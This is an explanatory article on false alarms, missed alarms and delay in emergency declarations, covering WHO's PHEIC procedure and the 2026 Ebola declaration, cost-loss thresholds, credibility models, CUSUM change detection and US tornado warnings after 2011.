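# False alarms, missed alarms and delay in emergency declarations

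## What an emergency declaration does and how it can go wrong

An emergency declaration is a formal statement by an authorised body that an emergency exists. Governments declare emergencies after earthquakes and floods, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declares them over disease outbreaks. A declaration triggers or permits special measures, such as releasing an agency's reserve funds or bringing into force duties that several parties accepted beforehand. The declaring body usually has to decide on limited evidence, and it may declare an emergency that does not exist, fail to declare a real one, or act too late. Guarding against needless declarations tends to make missed and late ones more common.

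### What a declaration adds to a warning

An emergency declaration changes what others may or must do, whereas a warning leaves them free to decide. If a forecaster expects a flood and urges a town to leave, the town can stay. Under the International Health Regulations, the rules on cross-border disease that bind nearly every state, WHO ordinarily may not make a government's report of an outbreak generally available to other governments until one of a few listed conditions is met, such as the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). After declaring a PHEIC, WHO's Director-General must also issue recommendations to governments and help them get vaccines, medicines and diagnostics. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) adds that a declaration brings technical teams, emergency funds and coordinated surveillance. When the Director-General declared a PHEIC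 over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026, a further US$3.4 million from WHO's contingency fund followed within days, as WHO (2026) announced at a press briefing.

The recommendations are only advice, and governments can ignore them. Much of a PHEIC's effect therefore depends on its credibility, meaning how ready those it addresses are to believe it and act on it. Some governments also go beyond what WHO recommends. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (Katz, 2009) describes countries that interrupted trade in American pork and quarantined North American citizens in spring 2009, although WHO had recommended no restrictions on trade or travel. Such reactions are part of the harm a needless declaration can do.

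The certifier is the person or body whose finding makes a declaration valid. For a PHEIC, that is the Director-General. Some declarations also depend on a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off agreed measures once the certifier finds it has been met. Suppose several AI developers agree to stop training larger models for three months as soon as any of their models can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. That capability is the trigger, and the developers name an outside testing institute as certifier. If the institute tests a new model on practice networks and certifies that it has the capability, the agreement obliges all the developers to pause, whereas rival firms could ignore the same result if an employee had merely posted it online.

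### Hits, false alarms, missed alarms and delay

At any given time the emergency is either real or not, and the certifier has either declared it or not. That makes four outcomes.

| | Emergency real | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Not declared** | Missed alarm | Correct silence |

In the AI example, a false alarm could occur if solutions to the practice networks had leaked into the model's training data, so that it could break into those networks by reproducing the solutions but could not break into any others. A missed alarm could occur if testers gave the model poor tools and never saw what it could do with good ones.

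The table does not show how long a declaration took. A declaration in week ten of an emergency counts as a hit, just like one in week two, though by week ten the measures may do little good. Delay, the time between the start of an emergency and its declaration, is therefore a third way to fail. It has up to three parts: the time until somebody detects the event, the time until tests or investigators confirm it, and the time the certifier then takes to decide. In an outbreak where cases double every two weeks, an eight-week delay multiplies the caseload by sixteen. It makes sense to count a declaration that comes too late to help as a missed alarm.

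The tradeoff between delay and false alarms is plainest at confirmation, since another round of tests catches some mistakes but takes another week. But delay can also build up before a certifier is involved. Three days after declaring the Ebola emergency of 2026, the Director-General said that WHO expected the numbers to keep rising because the virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected the outbreak. The declaration was a hit, but part of its delay came before WHO had anything to decide.

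### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Three measures describe a certifier's record. The hit rate, which weather services call the probability of detection, is the share of real emergencies for which the certifier gave an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without an emergency in which the certifier gave an alarm. The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that were false. The rate and the ratio are easy to confuse, but they differ widely when emergencies are rare.

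Suppose a monitoring system covers 1,000 weeks, 10 of which contain an emergency. It catches 9 of the 10 emergencies and raises a false alarm in 2% of the 990 quiet weeks, or about 20 weeks.

| | Emergency | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| **No alarm** | 1 | 970 | 971 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 9/10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is 20/990, so the system raises an alarm in only about 2% of quiet weeks. Yet the false-alarm ratio is 20/29, which means that about 69% of its alarms are false.

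The general relation is short. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of periods that contain an emergency. Then

false-alarm ratio = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp]

Most of the effect comes from p. With H and F unchanged, the ratio falls to about 17% if 100 of the 1,000 weeks contain an emergency, and rises to about 96% if only one does. Catching the tenth emergency hardly helps, because 20 of 30 alarms would still be false. To lower the ratio to 50%, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.9%. To lower it to 10%, they would have to cut the rate to 0.1%, or one false alarm in 990 quiet weeks.

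The gap between the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio is much smaller for more common events. In an invented year of daily rain forecasts from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR), with 105 wet days, the rate is 15% and the ratio 32%. Real forecasts of rare events are closer to the 1,000-week example. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) discusses the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley issued in the United States in the 1880s, which had a false-alarm rate of 2.6% although 72 of the 100 alarms were false. Finley advertised his forecasts as 96.6% correct, and a critic replied that he could have reached 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado. Similarly, the monitoring system above is right in 979 weeks out of 1,000, but a certifier who never raised an alarm would be right in 990. Overall accuracy is therefore almost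 useless for judging anyone who watches for rare events.

Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. In *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, Barnes, Schultz, Gruntfest and colleagues (2009) corrected their own earlier article and surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 articles that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Anyone who quotes a "FAR" should give its formula.

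The public notices the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that prove false. People hear 29 alarms, see 20 come to nothing, and have no reason to count the 970 weeks in which the system correctly gave no alarm. An engineer comparing two detectors will want both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because each is easy to improve alone. CAWCR points out that a forecaster can raise the hit rate simply by giving more alarms, and lower the false-alarm rate by giving fewer. A high false-alarm ratio doesn't prove that a system is bad. CAWCR accepts deliberate over-forecasting of a rare event when a miss would have very serious consequences, as with fog at airports.

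Another drawback of using the false-alarm rate for emergency declarations is that it requires a count of quiet periods. A weather service can count these by day and district, but there is no natural way to count the occasions when WHO might have declared an emergency and rightly did not.

### The legal test for an international health emergency

WHO's record is too short for this kind of statistical analysis. Evaborhene counted eight PHEICs in a February 2026 article, and the Ebola declaration came three months later. With so few cases, it makes sense to judge each one separately against the legal definition.

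Under Article 1 of the International Health Regulations, a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an "extraordinary event" that meets two conditions. It must pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and it must "potentially require a coordinated international response". The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. The disease need not have crossed a border yet, and the response need only be potentially necessary. The Director-General is certifying a risk, so an outbreak that stays small may still have met the definition. The AI trigger described earlier is different because the developers agreed on something a tester could measure.

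The procedure begins with the country where the event occurs. Its government assesses the event using a decision instrument annexed to the Regulations, and if the event may constitute a PHEIC, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, Article 12 requires consultation with the government concerned. Should the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee for its views on what to recommend. Should they fail to agree within 48 hours, the Committee gives its views on whether the event is a PHEIC, and the Director-General then decides. Article 12 also lists what the Director-General has to consider:

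- information from the affected state
- the decision instrument
- the Committee's advice
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with traffic

The Emergency Committee is a panel of experts whom the Director-General picks for each event, mainly from a standing roster. It should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its views to the Committee, but it may not ask for a postponement to do so. The Committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final determination.

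Directors-General have relied on the Committee less over time. For the first PHEIC, over influenza in April 2009, the Director-General convened the Committee and declared the emergency on the same day. In 2022 the Director-General declared one over mpox although the Committee had not recommended it, which according to Evaborhene had never happened before. On 17 May 2026 the Director-General declared the Ebola emergency before convening a Committee, also for the first time. The Committee met two days later and agreed. The legal basis for this is sound but slightly awkward. Once the Director-General and the affected states agree that there is an emergency, Article 12 refers only the question of recommendations to the Committee. But it also lists the Committee's advice among the things to consider, and the Committee had not yet given any when the Director-General declared the emergency.

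Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. A PHEIC qualifies if it is caused by a communicable disease and if wide geographical spread, overwhelmed health systems, and substantial social or economic disruption are each present or at high risk of occurring. The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as a PHEIC. He judged that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify.

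Like WHO, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, an African Union body, can declare an emergency, though only for the continent. It made its first such declaration, over mpox, in August 2024. WHO declared a PHEIC over mpox later that month. Evaborhene leaves open whether the African declaration influenced WHO's.

### Unjustified, or merely unneeded

When critics call a declaration a false alarm, they may mean that the evidence at the time gave the certifier no good reason to declare, or only that the emergency never arrived. A householder who smells gas and clears the building has acted well even if the smell turns out to come from a drain. Conversely, a certifier who declares on a rumour and is right by luck has still acted recklessly.

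Suppose the possible harm is great enough that declaring an emergency makes sense at a 30% chance of disaster. Out of ten declarations made at exactly that level, about seven will prove unneeded, and the certifier may have been right to make all ten. We can therefore tell very little about whether a single declaration was a good decision from the fact that no disaster followed.

The Ebola declaration of 2026 shows how uncertain the evidence can be when an emergency is declared. WHO's statement of 17 May, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), reported eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. Uganda had two confirmed cases in its capital, both in people who had travelled from the Congo and had no apparent link to each other. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, a sign that the outbreak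 was much larger than the case counts showed, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus. WHO admitted significant uncertainty about how many people were infected and how far the disease had spread. The same day, it withdrew one case, a traveller in Kinshasa, after a confirmatory test came back negative.

That evidence seems to meet the definition. The disease had already crossed a border, and the positive samples suggested that much of its spread was undetected. The declaration would have been just as justified if the outbreak had ended in June. Instead the outbreak continued, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in the Congo, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November. Those figures show that the declaration proved right, but its justification depends only on what WHO knew in May.

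Keeping the two apart is hard because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to think the ending was more foreseeable than it was. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had been told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to set their knowledge aside. If a certifier declares an emergency and nothing happens, weak signs look obviously weak and the declaration looks hysterical, but after a catastrophe the same signs look like proof that the certifier ignored.

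Reviewers can limit the damage by working from a dated record of what the certifier knew, how probable it thought the emergency was, and what harm it expected from declaring or waiting. WHO's May statement is a good record of the evidence, but it doesn't include a probability.

Records cannot show for certain what would have happened without the declaration. An outbreak that stops at forty cases because patients were isolated early looks the same as one that would have stopped at forty anyway. Some declarations counted as false alarms may therefore have been successes, but we cannot tell how many from the count alone.

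## How much evidence to demand before declaring

The threshold is the probability at which a certifier declares an emergency. A certifier should be able to explain why they chose 30% rather than 5% or 60%, most simply by comparing the losses from a needless response with the losses from having no response at all. The threshold can also shift a lot because a false alarm may weaken the response to the next declaration, and because a certifier who waits a week may know much more.

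### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that responding costs C whether or not the emergency is real, and that the response prevents a loss of L if it is. Let p be the probability that it is real. A certifier who declares incurs C. One who stays silent incurs L with probability p, which comes to pL on average. Declaring is cheaper whenever C is less than pL, or

p > C/L

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, the certifier should declare when the probability of an emergency exceeds the cost of responding divided by the loss the response would prevent. If the response would prevent a loss 20 times its cost, the certifier should declare at any probability above 5%.

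Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They assumed that responding would cost the villagers $60 (six people each losing an hour's work at $10) and that an attack would cost them $600 (three sheep at $200 each). On those figures, the boy should have cried wolf whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was at least 10%. Most of his alarms would then have been false, and the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

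Of the declarations made at a probability of exactly 5%, 19 in 20 will be false even if the certifier's probabilities are accurate. The overall false-alarm ratio is lower because some declarations are made at higher probabilities. If every probability from 0 to 100% were equally common, a 5% threshold would give a ratio of 47.5%, but for a rare hazard that seldom looks likely, the ratio would be much closer to 95%. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story from an online forum, the villagers find no wolf on the first day and decide that the boy is an alarmist, although two accurate 5% alarms in a row would both be false about 90% of the time.

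L is only the loss that a response would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. A certifier who hears of an outbreak late, when measures could prevent a loss of only 5 instead of 20, should use a threshold of 20%. C should include predictable overreactions, such as the bans on American pork in 2009. C and L often fall on different people. The country that reports an outbreak suffers much of the harm from a declaration, while its neighbours get much of the benefit, so they may disagree about the threshold even if they agree about the evidence.

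### Adding the cost of lost credibility

The cost-loss rule treats each declaration as if it were the last. If people respond less to the next declaration after a false alarm, the certifier should count that as a further cost, K. A missed alarm can also damage credibility, since people may stop relying on a body that failed to warn them. Call that cost M. The four outcomes then cost:

| | Emergency real | No emergency |
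|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | C | C + K |
| **Not declared** | L + M | 0 |

Declaring costs C + (1 − p)K on average, and staying silent costs p(L + M). Setting the first below the second and solving for p gives

p > (C + K) / (L + K + M)

This formula is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. With C = 1 and L = 20 as before, it gives these thresholds.

| K (credibility lost by a false alarm) | M (credibility lost by a missed alarm) | Threshold |
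|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0 | 24% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | 13% |
| 5 | 95 | 5% |

Concern for credibility raises the threshold considerably, and an equal concern about missed alarms barely lowers it again. The penalty for a missed alarm, M, must be 19 times the penalty for a false alarm, K, before the threshold returns to 5%. At a probability of 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 that the emergency is not real, so a certifier that declares at that level will incur K about 19 times for each time it avoids M.

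The threshold therefore depends heavily on K. A value of 5 is a quarter of L, which is roughly the damage if one false alarm led a quarter of the public to ignore the next real emergency. That would be a very strong cry-wolf effect. If only 5% ignored it, K would be about 1 and the threshold 9.5%. The credibility argument for a high threshold thus rests on a testable claim about how people behave after a false alarm.

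The formula treats K as fixed, although a tenth false alarm may do more or less damage than the first. It leaves out the credibility that hits may build. It applies the same K to a careful declaration that proved unneeded as to a reckless one, although an audience that can see the evidence might forgive the careful one. It also assumes that the certifier can assign a number to p.

### Models in which warnings lose their force

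Roulston and Smith built the cry-wolf effect into the cost-loss rule by letting the share of people who comply depend on the forecaster's whole record, instead of charging a fixed cost for each false alarm. They assumed that the forecast probabilities are accurate and, in the simplest version, that every probability comes up equally often. A higher warning threshold then means a lower false-alarm ratio (which they call the "false alarm rate"), and they supposed that compliance rises one for one with the threshold. If the forecaster warns at 5%, 5% of people comply, and if the forecaster warns only when certain, everyone does.

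For every unit of L, the average cost of a policy with threshold t and compliance q is

1/2 + q(C/L)(1 − t) − q(1 − t²)/2

The first term is the loss if nobody ever responds, the second is the cost of responding, and the third is the loss that responses prevent. Setting q = t and minimising gives a best threshold of about 1/√3, or 58%, when C is small compared with L, and it is still 58% with the 5% ratio used above. So a modest-looking assumption about human behaviour raises the threshold more than tenfold. Roulston and Smith noticed that the UK Met Office was then using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be hard to justify from the cost-loss rule alone.

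Under this assumption, however, a forecaster who follows the cost-loss rule at 5% loses 95% of the audience. Roulston and Smith therefore also tried milder versions, with compliance equal to t raised to a power λ. At λ = 0 everyone complies, and larger values represent less tolerant people. Roulston and Smith also considered cases where high probabilities are rare, as they are for most severe weather. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, nearly uniform probabilities and a λ of about 0.2, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it cut the average cost by more than half. But where confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, the best threshold saved less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster could rarely give.

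The second finding matters more for emergency declarations, because emergencies are rare and the evidence is seldom overwhelming. If the audience is that intolerant of false alarms, no choice of threshold helps much. Roulston and Smith also admitted that the relation between threshold and compliance was poorly understood. Their model assumes that a missed alarm never reduces compliance, which leaves out the one consideration that might favour a lower threshold.

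In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020) considered both false alarms and missed alarms, using WHO as their motivating example. In their model, an agency gets private early information about a series of possible disasters. Each time, it decides what to tell a stakeholder, such as a government, which has no information of its own and must decide whether to act. The agency's reputation is how accurate the stakeholder believes its information to be. After each event, the stakeholder compares the warning, or the silence, with what happened and revises that belief. The agency wants the right response today, but it also wants the stakeholder to listen next time. Economists call this a dynamic Bayesian persuasion game, a repeated game in which an informed party chooses how much to reveal to a party that updates its beliefs rationally.

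The results depend on where the agency's reputation stands:

- At a low reputation the agency downplays threats, and downplays them more as its reputation improves.
- A moderate reputation leads it to disclose everything it knows.
- At a high reputation it sometimes exaggerates, and exaggerates more as its reputation deteriorates.

These distortions are deliberate. An agency that downplays a threat may have seen plenty of evidence and kept quiet to protect its future influence. In *Warning against a pandemic*, de Véricourt explains that WHO might face such incentives because it depends on being believed and its mission is to protect the world, while governments look after their own populations. The three authors, interviewed in March 2020 for *COVID-19* (2020), added a short-run dilemma: an early warning gives people time to act, but a later one, based on more evidence, is more credible and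 less likely to cause needless panic.

Concern for credibility therefore always raises the threshold in Roulston and Smith's model, but in Alizamir and colleagues' model it can raise or lower the threshold, so a certifier would need to know its own standing before making any adjustment. Both results are theoretical. De Véricourt wrote that it was too early to say whether the latter model explained WHO's delay over COVID-19 and that only econometric studies could settle the question. The model does give a reason to be wary of guessing what evidence a certifier has from its silence.

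### When the certifier can wait

So far the certifier has had to declare now or never. Usually it can also wait for another report, and this changes the threshold again. Suppose that a test will settle the question in a week, and that a week's delay adds W to the harm if the emergency is real. Declaring now costs C. Waiting costs nothing if the test is negative, and C + W if it is positive, so it costs p(C + W) on average. The certifier should declare now only if

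p > C / (C + W)

With C = 1 and W = 5, the threshold is 17%, up from 5% under the cost-loss rule. If each false alarm also does 5 units of damage to credibility, the threshold rises to 55%. If a week's delay would lose everything worth saving (W = 19) and false alarms do not damage credibility, the threshold falls back to 5%. A high threshold is easiest to defend when decisive evidence is expected soon and the harm grows slowly.

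Few tests are conclusive within a week, though. Evidence more often comes in small pieces, so the certifier needs a rule for when it has enough.

### Sequential tests

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for how much evidence to demand during the Second World War. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more likely that observation is if the emergency is real than if it is not, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The tester accepts that the emergency is real if the total rises above an upper limit, dismisses it if the total falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, gives the average number of observations needed to confirm a real effect as about |ln α|/I, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and I is the average information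 in one observation.

Wald's test assumes that the emergency has either been there from the beginning or is not there at all. Someone who monitors a hazard has a different problem, because the emergency may start at any time. After a year of quiet, Wald's running total would be so far below zero that a real outbreak would need months to bring it back up. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a simple remedy, which is to reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative. His procedure is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

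new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log of this week's likelihood ratio)

For example, suppose a laboratory finds an unusual strain of a virus in 10% of quiet weeks and 50% of outbreak weeks. Finding the strain is five times as likely in an outbreak, so a week with the strain adds ln 5, or 1.6, to the total. Not finding it is 0.56 times as likely, so a week without it subtracts 0.6. Suppose also that the certifier declares an emergency when the total passes 4.6, and that an outbreak begins in week 1.

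| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strain found?** | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Running total** | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The alarm comes in week 8. No single week is decisive, and a certifier who looked at each week separately might dismiss them all.

The limit of 4.6 is ln 100. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that a limit of ln A keeps the average time between false alarms to at least A periods, so here the certifier would face a false alarm at most about once in 100 weeks. During an outbreak, half of the weeks add 1.6 and half take off 0.6, for an average gain of about 0.5 a week. This average gain, D, is the information that one period supplies. Its full name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures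 how different the data look before and after the emergency begins. The total has to climb to ln A at a rate of D per period, which gives

average delay ≈ ln(A)/D

In the example, the formula gives 4.6/0.5, or 9.2 weeks. Lorden showed in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no rule can achieve a shorter worst-case average delay than the formula gives. According to *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's procedure is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion when the distributions before and after the change are known.

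### What rarer false alarms cost in time

To make false alarms ten times rarer, the certifier must raise the limit by ln 10, or 2.3, which adds 2.3/D periods of delay. With D = 0.5 a week, the added delay is 4.6 weeks. False alarms would drop from one in about two years to one in about 19 years, and the certifier would declare after roughly 14 weeks instead of nine.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how fast the harm grows. A harm that doubles every three weeks grows by a factor of 2.9 in 4.6 weeks. In general, if harm grows at a continuous rate g, its size at the time of declaration is proportional to A raised to the power g/D. In this example, g is 0.23 a week and the power is 0.46. If g were larger than D, making false alarms ten times rarer would make the harm more than ten times larger.

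Better evidence makes the trade-off less severe. If the laboratory doubled D to 1 a week, perhaps by testing more samples, the tenfold improvement would take only 2.3 extra weeks and the harm would grow by a factor of 1.7. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts to make things up, estimates D at about 3.5 per token, or small piece of text. At that rate, the same improvement requires less than one extra token. Spending on surveillance may therefore do more good than further argument about the threshold.

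In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a rise in the average of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see by eye, starting at the 500th observation. With an alarm limit of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later, which would be two months of daily data. With a limit of 1, it would have detected the change sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

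Epidemic data show much the same pattern. Braca, Gaglione and colleagues (2020), in *Quickest Detection of COVID-19 Pandemic Onset*, adapted CUSUM to detect new waves of infection. They divided each day's new positive cases by the previous day's and tested whether the average ratio had risen above 1, above which cases grow exponentially. In their simulations, as the limit for raising an alarm increased, the delay grew almost linearly and the false-alarm risk fell almost exponentially. They ran the test on the second wave in ten US states and concluded that restrictions came later than the alarms would have suggested. A follow-up, *Quickest Detection and Forecast of Pandemic Outbreaks* (2021), puts the typical delay at a few days.

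These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Braca and colleagues set the risk at one false alarm in a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, by extending the straight line far beyond what they could simulate. Real false alarms would come much sooner from things outside the model, such as a batch of late test results, and they list cleaning such errors as future work. They were also looking for a second wave, with months of data on the same virus, whereas nobody knows the normal pattern so well at the start of an unfamiliar outbreak.

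### When the delay formula fails

The formula assumes that every period of an emergency supplies the same amount of information, but many emergencies grow, and their signals grow with them. Liang and colleagues analyzed a signal that rises exponentially against constant background noise. In that case, the delay depends on the logarithm of ln A, so extra caution adds very little delay. With a signal that doubles every three weeks, reducing false alarms from one in 100 weeks to one in 1,000 adds about 0.9 weeks by their approximation, compared with 4.6 weeks under the constant-information formula. The next tenfold reduction adds only 0.6 weeks.

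This helps a certifier who waits for more evidence, but less than it seems. The signal becomes clear quickly because the emergency is getting worse quickly. Real case counts also get noisier as they rise, and the delay still includes the weeks before anyone starts collecting data.

Evidence can also weaken over time, for example when people who notice a problem begin to hide it. Liang and colleagues found that the theory still holds if the information per period declines slowly enough. If it falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of periods since the emergency began, the total evidence grows only as fast as ln n. Reaching the threshold of ln A would then take roughly A periods, so the detector would need about as long to catch a real emergency as it normally goes between false alarms.

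A third difficulty is that the certifier may not know what the emergency will look like. CUSUM requires the likelihood of each observation both in quiet times and in an emergency. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* covers a case where the certifier knows only that some average stays below a fixed level in quiet times. The formula for the delay keeps the same form, but D shrinks to the smallest divergence between the emergency data and any pattern that would still count as quiet. A certifier who can't rule out innocent explanations therefore has to wait longer, and the formula shows roughly how much longer.

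Finally, the usual version of the formula assumes that the observations are independent. Ten newspaper stories that repeat one doctor's report supply little more information than the report itself. A certifier who counts them as ten observations will reach the limit much too early.

### Tornado warnings after 2011

The US National Weather Service raised its threshold for tornado warnings after 2011, and its records are good enough to show the effects. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, a Weather Service survey concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters then tried to reduce false alarms, even if that meant missing more storms and issuing warnings later.

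*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of before touchdown rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, then fell.

| Share of tornadoes with | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning before touchdown** | 70% | 63% | 53% | 47% | 53% | 50% |
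| **Warning only after touchdown** | 9% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| **No warning** | 21% | 26% | 35% | 41% | 35% | 36% |

The average notice given by warnings issued before touchdown also fell, from 18.8 minutes in 1986 to 2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012 to 2016.

False alarms fell little for such a large drop in detection. Brooks and Correia put the false-alarm ratio near 75% in the years up to 2011. The Christian Science Monitor reports that it fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the hit rate fell from 75% to 58% and the lead time from 15 minutes to eight. These hit rates and lead times differ from Brooks and Correia's because the Weather Service measures them differently. Its hit rate gives partial credit when a warning covers only part of a tornado's life, and its lead time counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes. The official lead time therefore falls whenever forecasters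 miss more tornadoes, even if their warnings come just as early, and this accounts for most of the apparent halving.

The ratio also doesn't show how many false alarms the forecasters avoided. If each successful warning covers one tornado, which is a rough approximation, the 2011 hit rate of 75% and false-alarm ratio of 73% imply about 278 warnings for every 100 tornadoes, of which 203 were false. The 2015 figures imply 193 warnings, of which 135 were false. So for every 100 tornadoes, the Weather Service missed 17 more but avoided about 68 false alarms, or four for each extra miss. About 20% of the warnings it stopped giving would have been right. By the cost-loss rule, dropping them makes sense only if a warning costs more than a fifth of the loss it prevents, or if the false alarms were doing a lot of damage to credibility.

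Brooks and Correia argue that forecasters were as good as before at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, but demanded more evidence before giving a warning. Better skill can increase hits without adding false alarms, as happened in the early 1990s, probably because of new Doppler radar. If only the amount of evidence demanded changes, hits and false alarms rise or fall together. After 2012 both fell, in the proportions expected if skill had stayed the same.

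Other explanations fit less well. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes stayed about the same, and by their estimate the small change explains less than a tenth of the drop in detection. The later years had fewer major outbreaks, which should have made false alarms more common. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had no such push against false alarms, hardly changed in 2012. That comparison is the most persuasive because the same service issued both kinds of warning.

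In 2012 the Weather Service also cut the default length of a tornado warning from 45 minutes to 30, which makes the effect of the threshold harder to isolate. Shorter warnings cover fewer tornadoes and give less notice even if the threshold stays the same. Brooks and Correia consider the threshold the more important cause but do not estimate how much each contributed. Their model predicts that cutting the false-alarm ratio by one point should lower detection by about two points. In the official figures for 2011 and 2015, detection fell by nearly six points for each point cut from the false-alarm ratio. The shorter warnings may explain some of the gap, as may chance differences between the two seasons.

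Whether the exchange was worth it depends on which tornadoes the forecasters missed. Detection fell most for the weakest tornadoes, rated EF0 and EF1 on a scale that runs to EF5. These seldom kill anyone, so the lower hit rate does much less harm than one would expect from the overall figures. The shorter notice may not matter much either, since earlier research cited by Brooks and Correia found that lead times up to about 15 minutes reduce deaths but longer ones add little or nothing. However, nobody has shown that the change saved lives. It could do so only if residents responded better to the remaining warnings, and Brooks has cautioned that social science on that question is often inconclusive.

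The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that since fiscal year 2011 the Weather Service had met its goal for the false-alarm ratio in 9 of 12 years but had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time. Separate goals make this result more likely because it is easy to improve one figure at the expense of the others. Brooks and Correia had recommended setting the goals for missed tornadoes and false alarms together. IDA, the research organisation that carried out the evaluation, also found the public lead-time figures confusing.

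Congress has asked for tornado predictions an hour ahead. With current forecasting skill, that would mean issuing warnings on much weaker evidence and accepting many more false alarms. Brooks told The Christian Science Monitor that predicting tornadoes that early without the extra false alarms would take a large improvement in skill, like the one radar brought in the 1990s.

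## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Whether issuing fewer tornado warnings saves lives depends on the size of the cry-wolf effect, which researchers have been trying to measure since the 1980s. Most laboratory experiments show an effect, though usually a small one. Studies of real warnings have mixed results, and several show no effect.

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, tested the idea experimentally in his 1984 book, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. He threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm reduced trust in the warning system. But someone who doubts a siren may still go down to the cellar, because going takes little effort and staying upstairs could be fatal. Later researchers therefore tried to measure what people do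 after a warning, or how many of them get hurt.

### Evidence from real warnings

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter analysed deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

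Those are large effects, but casualty records don't show whether anybody ignored a warning. Places where forecasters struggle to tell which storms will produce a tornado may also be more dangerous for other reasons, such as hills and trees that hide a tornado until it is close, and a regression can adjust only for the differences it includes.

Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and lead times had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in return for better detection, or by accepting worse detection in return for fewer false alarms. Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor that there was merit in reducing false alarms. His estimates support doing so through more skillful forecasting, but they don't clearly support it if forecasters would miss more storms as a result.

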